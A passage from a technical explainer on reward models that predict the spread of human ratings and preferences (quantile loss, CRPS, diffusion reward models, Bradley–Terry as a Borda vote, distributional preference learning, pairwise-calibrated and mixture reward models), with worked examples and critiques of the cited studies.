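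The predicted quantiles can also cross. If the model predicts each level separately, it may put the 60% point below the 50% point, which is impossible for a real distribution. Sorting the predictions fixes this and always reduces the total loss, because swapping two crossed predictions $q_1 > q_2$ at levels $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ lowers the loss by $(\tau_2 - \tau_1)(q_1 - q_2)$. Alternatively, the model can output the lowest quantile and then the positive gaps between successive quantiles.

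*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang et al.) criticises quantile models for unstable tails as well as for crossing. Few ratings fall in the tails, so a handful of unusual raters can shift the estimates there a lot. A quantile model also doesn't estimate the distribution beyond its outermost levels. If 3% of raters score a response 0 and everyone else scores it 1, all 19 quantiles from 5% to 95% equal 1 and don't reflect the objections. A developer who cares about rare objections needs lower levels, such as 1%, and enough ratings to estimate them.

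### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS replaces the RPS's sum over boundaries with an integral:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[y \le z]\big)^2\, dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the predicted share of ratings at or below $z$. If the model predicts a single value with certainty, the CRPS is simply the absolute error. For the divided response, the average scores are:

| Prediction | Average CRPS |
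|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.250 |
| Gaussian, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.6 | 0.297 |
| Gaussian, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.301 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.333 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.500 |

The true split scores best, as it should under a proper rule. The best single Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.6 under the CRPS and 0.5 under the log score. The uniform prediction scores better than both Gaussians under the log score but worse under the CRPS. When the model can't represent the true distribution, which approximation is best can depend on the choice of proper loss.

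The CRPS avoids two of the problems with Gaussian likelihoods. A mixture can't keep lowering its loss without limit by narrowing its curves, because its average CRPS for the divided response can't fall below 0.25. For a single Gaussian, the slope of the loss with respect to the mean is $2\Phi\big((\mu-y)/\sigma\big) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, so it always lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example with an error of 0.1, the slope is 0.16 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.05$, a sixfold difference compared with a hundredfold one under the log score.

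The CRPS is also twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 L_\tau\big(F^{-1}(\tau), y\big)\, d\tau,$$

where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the predicted quantile at level $\tau$. If the true split is the prediction and the rating is 0, the quantiles below the median have no loss, and those above it have a loss of $1-\tau$. Their integral is 0.125, and doubling it gives 0.25, which matches the table. Training a model on 19 evenly spaced quantiles is therefore approximately the same as training it on the CRPS.

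### Scoring a set of sampled predictions

A language model can describe a distribution without a special output layer by answering the same question several times. The CRPS suits this approach because a developer can calculate it from samples. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the prediction,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

The first term penalises distance from the rating, and the second gives credit for spread.

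*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to train language models. The model makes 12 predictions for each input, and the reward for the set is its negative CRPS. Each prediction's reward is how much the set's reward would drop without it.

They give an example with a target of 5 and predictions of 3, 4 and 8. The negative CRPS of the set is −0.89. Without the 3 it would be −1.00, and without either the 4 or the 8 it would be −1.25. Each prediction's reward is the amount it adds to the score, so the 3 gets 0.11 and the 4 gets 0.36. The 8 also gets 0.36, because it is the only prediction above the target. A reward based on squared error would penalise the 8 most, with −9 compared with −1 for the 4.

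With few samples, the formula slightly undervalues spread because it averages over all pairs, including each prediction paired with itself. If 60% of people give a 1 and 40% give a 0, the best policy under this reward predicts 1 about 61% of the time with 12 samples and 70% of the time with two. Averaging only over the pairs that don't match a prediction with itself removes the bias.

Park and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, on predicting how much time or memory code uses, and on predicting properties of molecules. Compared with a squared-error reward, the method raised the rank correlation for code running time from 0.60 to 0.66 and lowered the error for one molecular property from 0.822 to 0.776. After the same recalibration for both, the coverage of the models' 90% intervals was off by an average of 0.03 across five datasets with the method and 0.42 with squared error.

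They also trained separate output layers with a Gaussian log score, a Gaussian CRPS and the quantile loss. All three did worse than the squared-error reward on the code and molecule tasks, with correlations of 0.57–0.58 and errors of 0.907–0.920. But a separate output layer trained with squared error did even worse, with a correlation of 0.23 and an error of 0.946. The weak results may therefore come from using a separate output layer rather than from the distributional losses.

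Each input in these tasks had only one target, and none of the targets were human ratings of AI responses. To use the method for preferences, a developer could average the reward over several people's ratings of the same response. It is an open question whether the method would learn how people's ratings vary.

### A quantile reward model

Dorka built a reward model with the quantile loss. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, safety and code readability, it predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%. An 8-billion-parameter language model that others had already trained as a reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of features. Dorka kept this model's weights fixed and fitted a separate linear regression for each attribute and quantile, 361 in total. Another small network uses the prompt to set how much each attribute counts.

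The quantile model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, which uses a similar method but predicts one number per attribute. It did better in three of the four categories and worse on safety. Dorka suggests that the quantile model handles conflicting annotations better. However, a score near 91% on about 3,000 pairs has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the 0.4-point lead is weak evidence that quantiles improve ranking, though it is better evidence that they don't harm it.

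The step that combines the attributes doesn't work quite as described. Dorka calls the result a mixture, but the formula averages the quantiles:

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_m g_m Q_m(\tau),$$

where $Q_m(\tau)$ is the quantile of attribute $m$ at level $\tau$ and $g_m$ is the attribute's weight. Suppose everyone scores a response 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, and both attributes have a weight of one half. Every quantile of the combined distribution is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A mixture would average the cumulative distributions instead, and would put half the probability at 0.2 and half at 0.8.

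Averaging the quantiles can be correct. If each person's overall score is a weighted average of their attribute scores, everyone in this example would give 0.5. But the formula assumes that the people who are harshest on one attribute are also the harshest on the others. If half the raters gave 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and the other half did the reverse, everyone's overall score would be 0.5, but the formula would predict that half give 0 and half give 1. The mean is the same in all these cases, so the RewardBench result doesn't depend on whether the quantiles are averaged.

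It is also unclear whose disagreement the model learned. Several of its training datasets, including the largest, contain ratings by language models, and Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting human annotations to future work. Some of the predicted spread probably comes from differences between responses that the linear regressions can't distinguish.

### Learning a distribution by removing noise

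Wang and colleagues replace the output layer of a reward model with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Like Dorka, they freeze the language model that reads the prompt and response. They train only a small network of about 12 million parameters, which gradually turns random noise into a set of scores. Running this network many times gives a sample from the predicted distribution.

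To train it, they take a recorded score $r_0$ and mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard bell curve:

$$r_t = a\,r_0 + b\,\varepsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1.$$

The network receives the noisy score $r_t$, the noise level and the features of the prompt and response, and predicts the noise $\varepsilon$. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise.

Squared error on the reward itself can't learn a distribution, because the network has the same input for every rating of a response and can only output their mean. With added noise, the input also contains a blurred version of one person's score. The best prediction is still an average, but there is now a different average for each noisy score. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the original score, since $r_0 = (r_t - b\varepsilon)/a$. For the divided response, Bayes' rule gives the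 best prediction of the original score:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_0 \mid r_t] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(r_t - a/2)/b^2}}.$$

| Noise | Best prediction if $r_t = 0.3$ | Best prediction if $r_t = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ($b = 0.995$) | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Medium ($b = 0.71$) | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Light ($b = 0.2$) | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The network can do little better than predict the mean when the noise is heavy, but it can usually tell which group the score came from when the noise is light. To generate a score, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, moving towards its current prediction. As the noise falls, these predictions move towards 0 or 1, and half of the starting points end up at each.

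The same reasoning applies to other distributions. If $p_t$ is the density of the noisy scores, the slope of $\log p_t$ at $r_t$ is $-\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid r_t]/b$. A network that correctly predicts the average noise at every noise level has therefore learned these slopes, which are enough to reconstruct the original distribution without assuming its shape.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version on preference pairs. Pairs have no numerical scores to add noise to, so they assigned a score of 0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the other. They also added a Bradley–Terry loss to encourage the model to score the preferred response higher. If similar responses win 70% of their comparisons, the denoising loss teaches the model to put 70% of the probability at 0.5 and 30% at −0.5. The peaks are at these two values because the researchers chose them as targets, so two peaks alone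 are not evidence that people are divided about how good the response is.

Wang and colleagues also change the distribution through the settings they use to generate scores. They compare the network's noise prediction with one it makes without seeing the prompt and response, then multiply the difference by seven. This exaggerates whatever distinguishes the response from an average one. For example, if overall scores split 50/50 and this response's scores split 60/40, a multiplier of seven would turn the latter into about 94/6 (the actual procedure only approximates this). With a multiplier of 1, which leaves the learned distribution unchanged, accuracy on RewardBench v2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell from 65.6% to 57.6%. Using 100 denoising steps instead of 10 lowered accuracy to 49.4%, although more steps should normally follow the learned distribution more closely. The best settings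 for ranking responses may therefore not be the best for predicting how people disagree.

### How accurate the diffusion model is

Wang and colleagues compared reward models on six scores from five benchmarks, most of which test whether a model prefers the better response. The last column below leaves out RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Reward model | Average of six scores | Average without RMB |
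|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Gaussian | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| FsfairX (scalar) | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| Quantile | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| ArmoRM (scalar) | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar, other data) | 76.9 | 76.0 |

The diffusion model's lead over the quantile model depends entirely on RMB, where it scored 78.0 and the quantile model scored 61.1. Wang and colleagues took some of the competitors' scores from an earlier publication, so differences in test procedure could explain part of the gap.

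The quantile model, ArmoRM and the diffusion model reportedly share the same training data and underlying language model, so that only the output layer differs. But the quantile model in the comparison is QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, whose name suggests that it is based on Llama 3.1, while the diffusion model uses FsfairX, which is based on Llama 3. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output layer.

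FsfairX is a useful comparison because it is the same frozen language model with its original scalar output. Replacing that output raised the average by 1.9 points, or 0.8 without RMB, but the new layer also learned from additional data. Repeating the scoring with ten random seeds changed the diffusion model's average by only about 0.2 points, but this doesn't measure how much the results would vary if Wang and colleagues retrained the model. They also chose its settings using RewardBench v2, one of the five benchmarks.

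The Skywork model's lead of more than ten points suggests that better training data can matter much more for ranking than the shape of the output. Average accuracy is also a poor test of a distributional model because it doesn't measure whether the predicted spread matches human ratings.

The added scoring time is modest, at 64 milliseconds per response compared with 39 for FsfairX. Drawing 32 samples took hardly longer than drawing one. Using multiple samples matters because accuracy on RewardBench v2 was only 56.5% with a single draw.

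### Dividing the scale into bins

For a single score on a slider, a simpler method is to divide the scale into about 20 intervals, have the model output a probability for each, and train it with cross-entropy or the RPS. The divided response then has half its probability in the lowest interval and half in the highest. This method avoids crossing quantiles and collapsing curves, and the model can't predict scores outside the scale.

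Wang and colleagues object that the width of the intervals limits such models. With 20 equal intervals, however, rounding a score to the middle of its interval moves it by at most 0.025, probably less than many people's own scores would vary from one day to the next. With many more intervals, each contains few ratings, and the RPS becomes more attractive because it uses the intervals' order.

Intervals become impractical when the developer wants to know how several attributes vary together, such as whether the people who find a response unhelpful also find it unsafe. Dividing each of 19 attributes into 20 intervals would create more than $10^{24}$ combinations. A diffusion model can generate all 19 scores at once without listing the combinations. But it can learn how two attributes vary together only from examples that have labels for both, and each of Wang and colleagues' training examples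 has labels for only some of the 19.

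## Learning a spread from pairwise comparisons

Many preference datasets contain no ratings, only records of which of two responses a person preferred. A reward model can use these records to learn a score for each response. It can also learn something about how much people's opinions of a response vary, though much less than it could from ratings.

### What the Bradley–Terry loss learns

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a score $s$. The chance that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

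$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a} + e^{s_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}.$$

The loss for one comparison is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer $a$, and write $d = s_a - s_b$. The slope of the average loss with respect to $d$ is the predicted share minus the observed share,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} - p,$$

so the loss is lowest when the two shares match, at $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

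The pairwise loss is cross-entropy on a yes/no label, so for a single pair it recovers exactly the fraction of people who prefer each option. It depends only on which option won each comparison, not on how much better each person found the winner, so it is not mean regression.

The difference matters in the college-admissions example, where advice about the Pell Grant has a benefit of −1 for 80% of users and +10 for the other 20%. The average is +1.2, so a model trained on the benefits with squared error would favour the advice. In a comparison, only 20% of users prefer to see it, so the learned score difference is $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, and a policy trained on that score would leave the advice out. If the benefit to the 20% were 1,000 instead of 10, the average would rise to 199.2, but the score difference would still be −1.39.

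### Preference learning as a vote

With more than two responses, one score per response has to account for many comparisons at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any response any score, and raters who compare every pair equally often.

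The proof starts from the slope of the total loss with respect to one response's score, which is the sum of the gaps between predicted and observed shares over all its opponents. At the minimum this is zero, so

$$\sum_{c \ne a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a - s_c)}} = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a, c),$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ and the right side is the number it really gets. If $a$ has a higher score than $b$, the model predicts that $a$ does better against every third response, and that $a$ beats $b$ more than half the time. So $a$ has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

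The result can differ from both the mean and the majority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example:

| Response | Value to people | Mean value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

A has by far the highest mean, and 60% of people prefer it to B. But B gets the highest score, because 90% of people prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C. The fitted scores also get the shares wrong, because two score differences can't match three unrelated shares. They predict that 46% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do.

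Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) show in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a learned reward depends on which responses the raters compared. They also note that a population can have circular preferences even if no individual does. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If the developer removed C from the data, A would score higher than B.

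Munos and colleagues avoid this by training a model that takes both responses as input and directly predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other. Cross-entropy then recovers the share for each pair separately, even when the preferences are circular. But the model doesn't estimate anything about a single response, so a developer can't use it to find the responses that people disagree about most.

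Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile across people. Its percentile for one person is the share of all responses that the person values less, with ties counted as half. An extreme opinion therefore affects the count only by moving a response up or down that person's own ranking. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which is also why the students who badly need grant advice are outvoted.

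A voting rule also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose three people rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. If a response gets one point for every comparison it wins, A has 8 points and B has 7. If the two who favour B pretend to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 and B wins.

Preference learning ranks responses by their means if people's deviations from the mean are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for each response (with a mild condition on its shape). The distributions differ in the grant example, because opinions vary far more about including the advice than about leaving it out.

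### Why no loss can recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, with the Bradley–Terry loss or any other, can always work out from comparisons which response has the higher average value, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two responses, the first of which everyone values at 0. In one population, half the people value the second at 3 and half at −1, averaging +1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, averaging −1. Exactly half the people in each population prefer the second response, so the comparisons look identical and any method must give the same answer for both, which is wrong for at least one of them.

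To separate the two populations, a developer has to collect more information than the choice itself, such as how strongly each person prefers the winner. MultiPref's two labels, "slightly better" and "significantly better", can't measure a gain of 10 points against a loss of 1, but they provide some of that information.

### Two distributional losses

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their approach distributional preference learning. The model outputs a distribution of values for each response instead of one score, and the loss is again the negative log probability of the person's choice.

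In the Gaussian version, response $a$ has mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. If the model draws a value for each response independently, the difference between the two values is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_a - \mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2$. The probability that $a$ wins is the probability that this difference is positive, so the loss when $a$ wins is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

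where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, as before. (If every response had the same spread, this would be the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.)

Suppose the means are 1 and 0:

| Standard deviation of each response | Predicted share for the first | Loss if the first wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.08 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.45 | 1.02 |

Compared with a narrow spread, a wide spread raises the loss a little when people choose the response predicted to win, and lowers it a lot when they choose the other one. If 64% of people prefer the first response, the average loss is 0.97 with the narrow spread and 0.65 with the wide one. If 92% prefer it, the narrow spread is better, with an average loss of 0.28 compared with 0.49 for the wide one.

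A single pair can't determine the spread, though, because means only 0.25 apart with standard deviations of 0.5 would also predict 64%. The model has to learn the spread by comparing a response with several others. For example, a prompt might have a good plain answer, a poor plain answer, and an answer written as a joke. Nearly everyone (99.8%) prefers the good answer to the poor one, while the joke beats the poor answer 60% of the time and the good answer 40% of the time. If opinions of the joke varied as little as opinions of the plain answers, it would beat the poor answer about 92% of the time and the good one about 8%. To match the observed shares, its standard deviation has to be nearly eight times as large as theirs. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three shares, because under that model the joke's two results imply that only 69% of people prefer the good answer to the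 poor one.

The categorical version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for $n$ evenly spaced values $u_1 < \dots < u_n$. Its loss when $a$ wins is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_i(a)\,p_j(b)\,w_{ij},$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability that response $a$ has value $u_i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i > u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum goes through every combination of values and adds up the probability of those in which $a$ comes out ahead. This version can represent two opposed groups, because it can put half the probability at the top of the scale and half at the bottom.

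Neither version can learn from pairwise comparisons that the grant advice helps on average. A Gaussian with the true mean benefit of 1.2 and standard deviation of 4.4 would predict that 61% of users prefer the advice. Since only 20% do, training pushes the mean below zero, and the model still ranks the advice below leaving it out. The categorical version can predict 20% correctly by putting 80% of the probability below zero and 20% above. But its loss doesn't depend on how far above zero it puts the 20%, and the mean does. With the 80% at −1, the mean is +1.2 if the rest is at 10 and −0.6 if it is at 1.

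The methods do better at identifying the responses people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested them on the options between 0 and 1, where people disagree only about the value of those from 0.8 upwards. An ordinary preference model closely followed the Borda count, which is a poor guide to average value here. Options 0.4 and 0.9 both have a Borda count of 0.5, but their average values are 0.4 and 0.9. The distributional models correctly gave a wide spread to the options above 0.8.

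### Measuring hidden context in a dataset

The explained variance, $r^2$, gives a single number for how much hidden context affects a dataset. For their distributional models, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute it as

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)$ is the variance of the predicted means across responses, and $\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]$ is the average predicted variance within a response. It is 1 if the model predicts no disagreement at all.

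They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Mixing the two sets creates a hidden context, because the model isn't told which question the rater was answering. At first the prompts gave it away, since the prompts in the harmlessness set were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. So they had GPT-3.5, an older language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set:

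| Training data | $r^2$, Gaussian | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions $r^2$ is clearly lowest for the mixed data, as it should be. Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to make the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers. The absolute values are hard to interpret, however, because 0.53 corresponds to mixed criteria in one column and a single criterion in the other. A developer with one dataset and one value of $r^2$ would therefore have little to compare it with. Part of the gap between the columns may come from a term added to stabilise the categorical version, which lowers the loss for spread-out predictions. The single-criterion models also went through their data twice and the mixed models only once, so memorisation might explain some of the difference between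 rows.

The test is also easy, because the researchers built the conflict into the data. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when both used the same criterion, so even the single-criterion sets contain two kinds of labeller.

### What the spread does not mean

Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten changes neither the predicted shares nor the Gaussian loss. A standard deviation of 2 therefore measures only how large the disagreement is compared with the differences between means. $r^2$ also stays the same, because both of its parts grow by the same factor.

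People usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the model could use a different scale for each prompt, or add a constant to all the means for one prompt, without changing the loss. Adding a constant for some prompts and not others would also change $r^2$. The same network handles every prompt and probably uses similar scales, but the comparisons don't require this. A larger predicted spread for an answer on tax law than for a poem therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree more about the answer.

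Both losses also draw the two values independently, although one person judges both responses. Some people are generous to everything and others are harsh. Suppose each response's values have a standard deviation of 2, the means are 1 and 0, and the correlation between a person's two values is 0.9. The variance of the difference is then

$$4 + 4 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 2 \times 2 = 0.8,$$

and 87% of people prefer the first response, instead of the 64% that independent draws would give. A model that assumes independence can match the 87% with these means only by learning standard deviations of about 0.63, less than a third of the real ones. This does no harm if the developer wants to predict who wins. It matters if the developer reads the output as the distribution of ratings that people would give, for example to estimate how many would find the response unacceptable.

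Even splits are harder still to interpret, because half of the raters may strongly prefer each response, or everyone may be indifferent and pick at random. In the Gaussian version, the model predicts 50% whenever the means are equal, whatever the spreads are. The loss is then 0.69 and its slope with respect to the spread is zero, so training on the pair doesn't help the model tell the two cases apart.

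Asking the same person again would help distinguish firm views from indifference. People with a firm view would repeat their choice, and indifferent people would repeat it only half the time. The 68% retest figure from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* lies between the two. A "no preference" button would identify indifferent people without a second round of questions, if they use it honestly.

### Several raters per pair

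The simplest improvement is to have several people judge each pair and keep their votes. If three of four raters prefer $a$, the soft label is 0.75, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a score difference of $\log 3 = 1.10$. As with ratings, training on the four votes one by one gives the same result. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the model learns to treat a narrow majority as nearly unanimous. But soft labels don't change what a score can represent. The joke still has only one number, and the grant advice still gets −1.39.

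Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) go further in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* by training several reward functions, each with a weight. Every reward function votes for the response it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes is the prediction:

$$\hat p(a \succ b) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}[r_j(a) > r_j(b)],$$

where $r_j$ is a reward function and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if these vote shares match the shares of raters on every pair. One reward function scores both responses, much as one person judges both, so the independence problem disappears.

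Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward functions can approximate a population's vote shares well. If someone could pick $k$ people at random and copy their preferences exactly, the sample's vote share on a pair would have variance $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the population's vote share. This variance is at most $1/(4k)$, so with 25 reward functions the average squared error would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. At least one set of 25 must do as well as the average. Finding a good set is harder because nobody observes a person's full preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

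In practice, the method trains one reward model at a time on what the earlier ones got wrong, and refits the models' weights after each addition. Suppose 75% of raters prefer $a$ to $b$ and the first model ranks $a$ higher. The weighted share of models that rank $a$ higher is then 100%, 25 points too high, so the next model learns to rank $b$ higher. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would match the raters exactly.

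The method needs more than one judgment per pair, but it does not require the raters' identities. Halpern and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries with about 7.6 raters per pair, and PersonalLLM, whose ten "raters" are model-based scores. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four reward models often had clearly lower squared error than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

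That benchmark is weaker than it sounds, because the single model in question can only predict 0% or 100%. If a share $m$ of raters is in the minority on a pair, the best such prediction has a squared error of $m^2$. Always predicting 50% has an error of

$$(0.5 - m)^2 = m^2 + 0.25 - m,$$

which is lower on average whenever the average minority is larger than 25%. In MultiPref the average minority is 37%, and in HelpSteer2 it is 26%. Judging by these averages, which cover the whole datasets and not just the held-out prompts, a model that knows nothing and always answers 50% would beat the single-model limit on both. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can also predict any share it likes, and would have been a fairer opponent.

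The reward models differ from each other. Halpern and colleagues had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rank correlations between models on MultiPref ranged from −0.33 to 0.69. It is less clear that each model represents a viewpoint somebody holds. Where the existing set already matches the raters, there is no error left to fit, so training does not move a new model towards the response people prefer. Some later models may just correct the earlier ones.

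Matching the split on every pair also leaves much of the distribution undetermined. Suppose people split evenly over A and B, and evenly over C and D. The people who prefer A might all prefer C, or they might all prefer D, and a calibrated set could describe either. Similarly, if half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair is evenly split and B is nobody's favourite. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair is still evenly split, but B is the favourite of a third of people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can't be distinguished from pairs alone, and suggest asking people to rank more responses at once.

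### Keeping one person's judgments together

Recording an anonymous code for each rater would settle the first of these cases, because the developer could check whether the people who chose A also chose C, provided each rater judges enough pairs. Many datasets have no such codes, so Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues try to recover coherent viewpoints without them in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024).

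One objection is that a separate distribution for every item loses track of who holds which opinion. Suppose one group values items A and B at 1 and item C at 0, and an equally large group values A and B at 0 and C at 1. Each item has the same 50/50 distribution. But a plan that delivers A and B gives the first group 2 and the second group nothing, while a plan that delivers B and C gives each group 1. A model with only the per-item distributions can't distinguish the fair plan from the unfair one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say this isn't an issue when a language model gives a single response, because the risk then depends only on that response's distribution. It would matter for an assistant that takes many steps on someone's behalf.

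One method starts with a large set of random reward functions and goes through the recorded comparisons one at a time, in random order. At each comparison, it discards every remaining reward function that ranks the pair the wrong way, unless that would discard all of them. The last one left goes into the next generation. The method repeats this with new random orders until the generation is full, and makes small random changes to the survivors to produce new candidates. When comparisons from two groups contradict each other, the method follows whichever comes first, so different orders favour different groups.

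The method doesn't need rater codes or several votes per pair. To choose a reward function for a particular group, however, the developer needs some comparisons known to come from that group. On the same options between 0 and 1, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a sample 2% as large as the training set and recovered suitable reward functions for both groups. A Bayesian method they tried for comparison found only one. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average of their reward functions scored the harmful answer higher for 17.6% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model, but was about two points less accurate on helpfulness.

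The theory behind the method makes the strong assumption that people never make mistakes when choosing. A single wrong label early in the shuffle can eliminate the reward function that best describes a group. If a fifth of recorded choices were mistakes, the first ten comparisons in a shuffle would all be correct only 11% of the time. Apart from the language-model test, the experiments used simulated groups whose choices contained no mistakes.

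### Mixtures with a visible context

If the developer can supply some of the hidden context, a reward model can use it. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) represents a reward as a mixture of Gaussians. It adds several small output layers, or heads, to a frozen reward model, and each head predicts its own mean and standard deviation for a response. The heads first learn from ordinary comparisons, with no information about context. They then stay fixed while a small network called a router learns how much weight to give each head, based on the prompt and, if there is one, a description of the context.

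The first stage needs only a large pool of single comparisons. The second needs a smaller set in which each comparison comes with its context. For one of the two main tests, Zhou and colleagues used RPR, a synthetic dataset in which every pair has two criteria that favour opposite responses. The other test asked which of two HelpSteer2 responses is better on a particular attribute, such as verbosity:

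| Model | HelpSteer2 accuracy | RPR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry score | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| MiCRo (another mixture, same data) | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| PRISM | 79.1% | 83.2% |

Most of the 17-point gain on RPR probably comes from the context. A model that isn't given the criterion can't determine which answer is right, and MiCRo, which is given it, does nearly as well as PRISM. Both tests measure accuracy at picking the winner, and neither compares the mixture's predictions with vote shares, so the results don't show whether the mixture matches how a group of raters would split.

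Zhou and colleagues interpret differences between the heads' means as differences in taste, and each head's standard deviation as the model's own uncertainty. The predicted standard deviations support this interpretation, since they were about 25% larger on an unfamiliar benchmark than on HelpSteer2. But the loss doesn't enforce the separation. When a head ranks a pair the wrong way, training widens its standard deviation, whether the head lacks information or the rater has different tastes. A developer who wanted to use the two quantities for different purposes would have to check them against repeated human judgments.

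PRISM also brings back the independence problem, because it picks a head for each response separately. Suppose there are two equally weighted heads with very small standard deviations. One scores response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other scores A at 3 and B at 2. Both heads prefer A. But PRISM also considers the case where the first head scores A and the second scores B, which B wins by 2 to 1, so it predicts that only 75% of people prefer A. Zhou and colleagues defend the extra combinations on the grounds that several criteria can matter at once and that the training signal is smoother. For predicting how people split, it makes more sense to use the same head for both responses,

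$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_k \pi_k\, P_k(a \succ b),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of head $k$ and $P_k$ is that head's own prediction. This gives 100% in the example.

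## Fitting the model

After choosing a target and a loss, a developer has to decide which part of the model to train. An LLM judge already produces a probability for every rating, so the least demanding option is to rescale those probabilities without changing the model. The developer can also train a new output layer, correct the model's internal state partway through its computation, or fine-tune its weights. With these methods, the model can learn more about which responses divide people, but they require more data and computing.

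### Reading probabilities from rating tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Lyu and colleagues use these logits to get a distribution from a judge without generating any text. Their prompt names the criterion, assigns a letter to each point on the scale, and ends with an instruction to return one rating token. They then convert the logits of those letters to probabilities with the softmax formula, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. If the logits for ratings 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 3, 8 and 5, the judge gives 94.5% to a rating of 4, 4.7% to a 5 and less than 1% to the other three combined.

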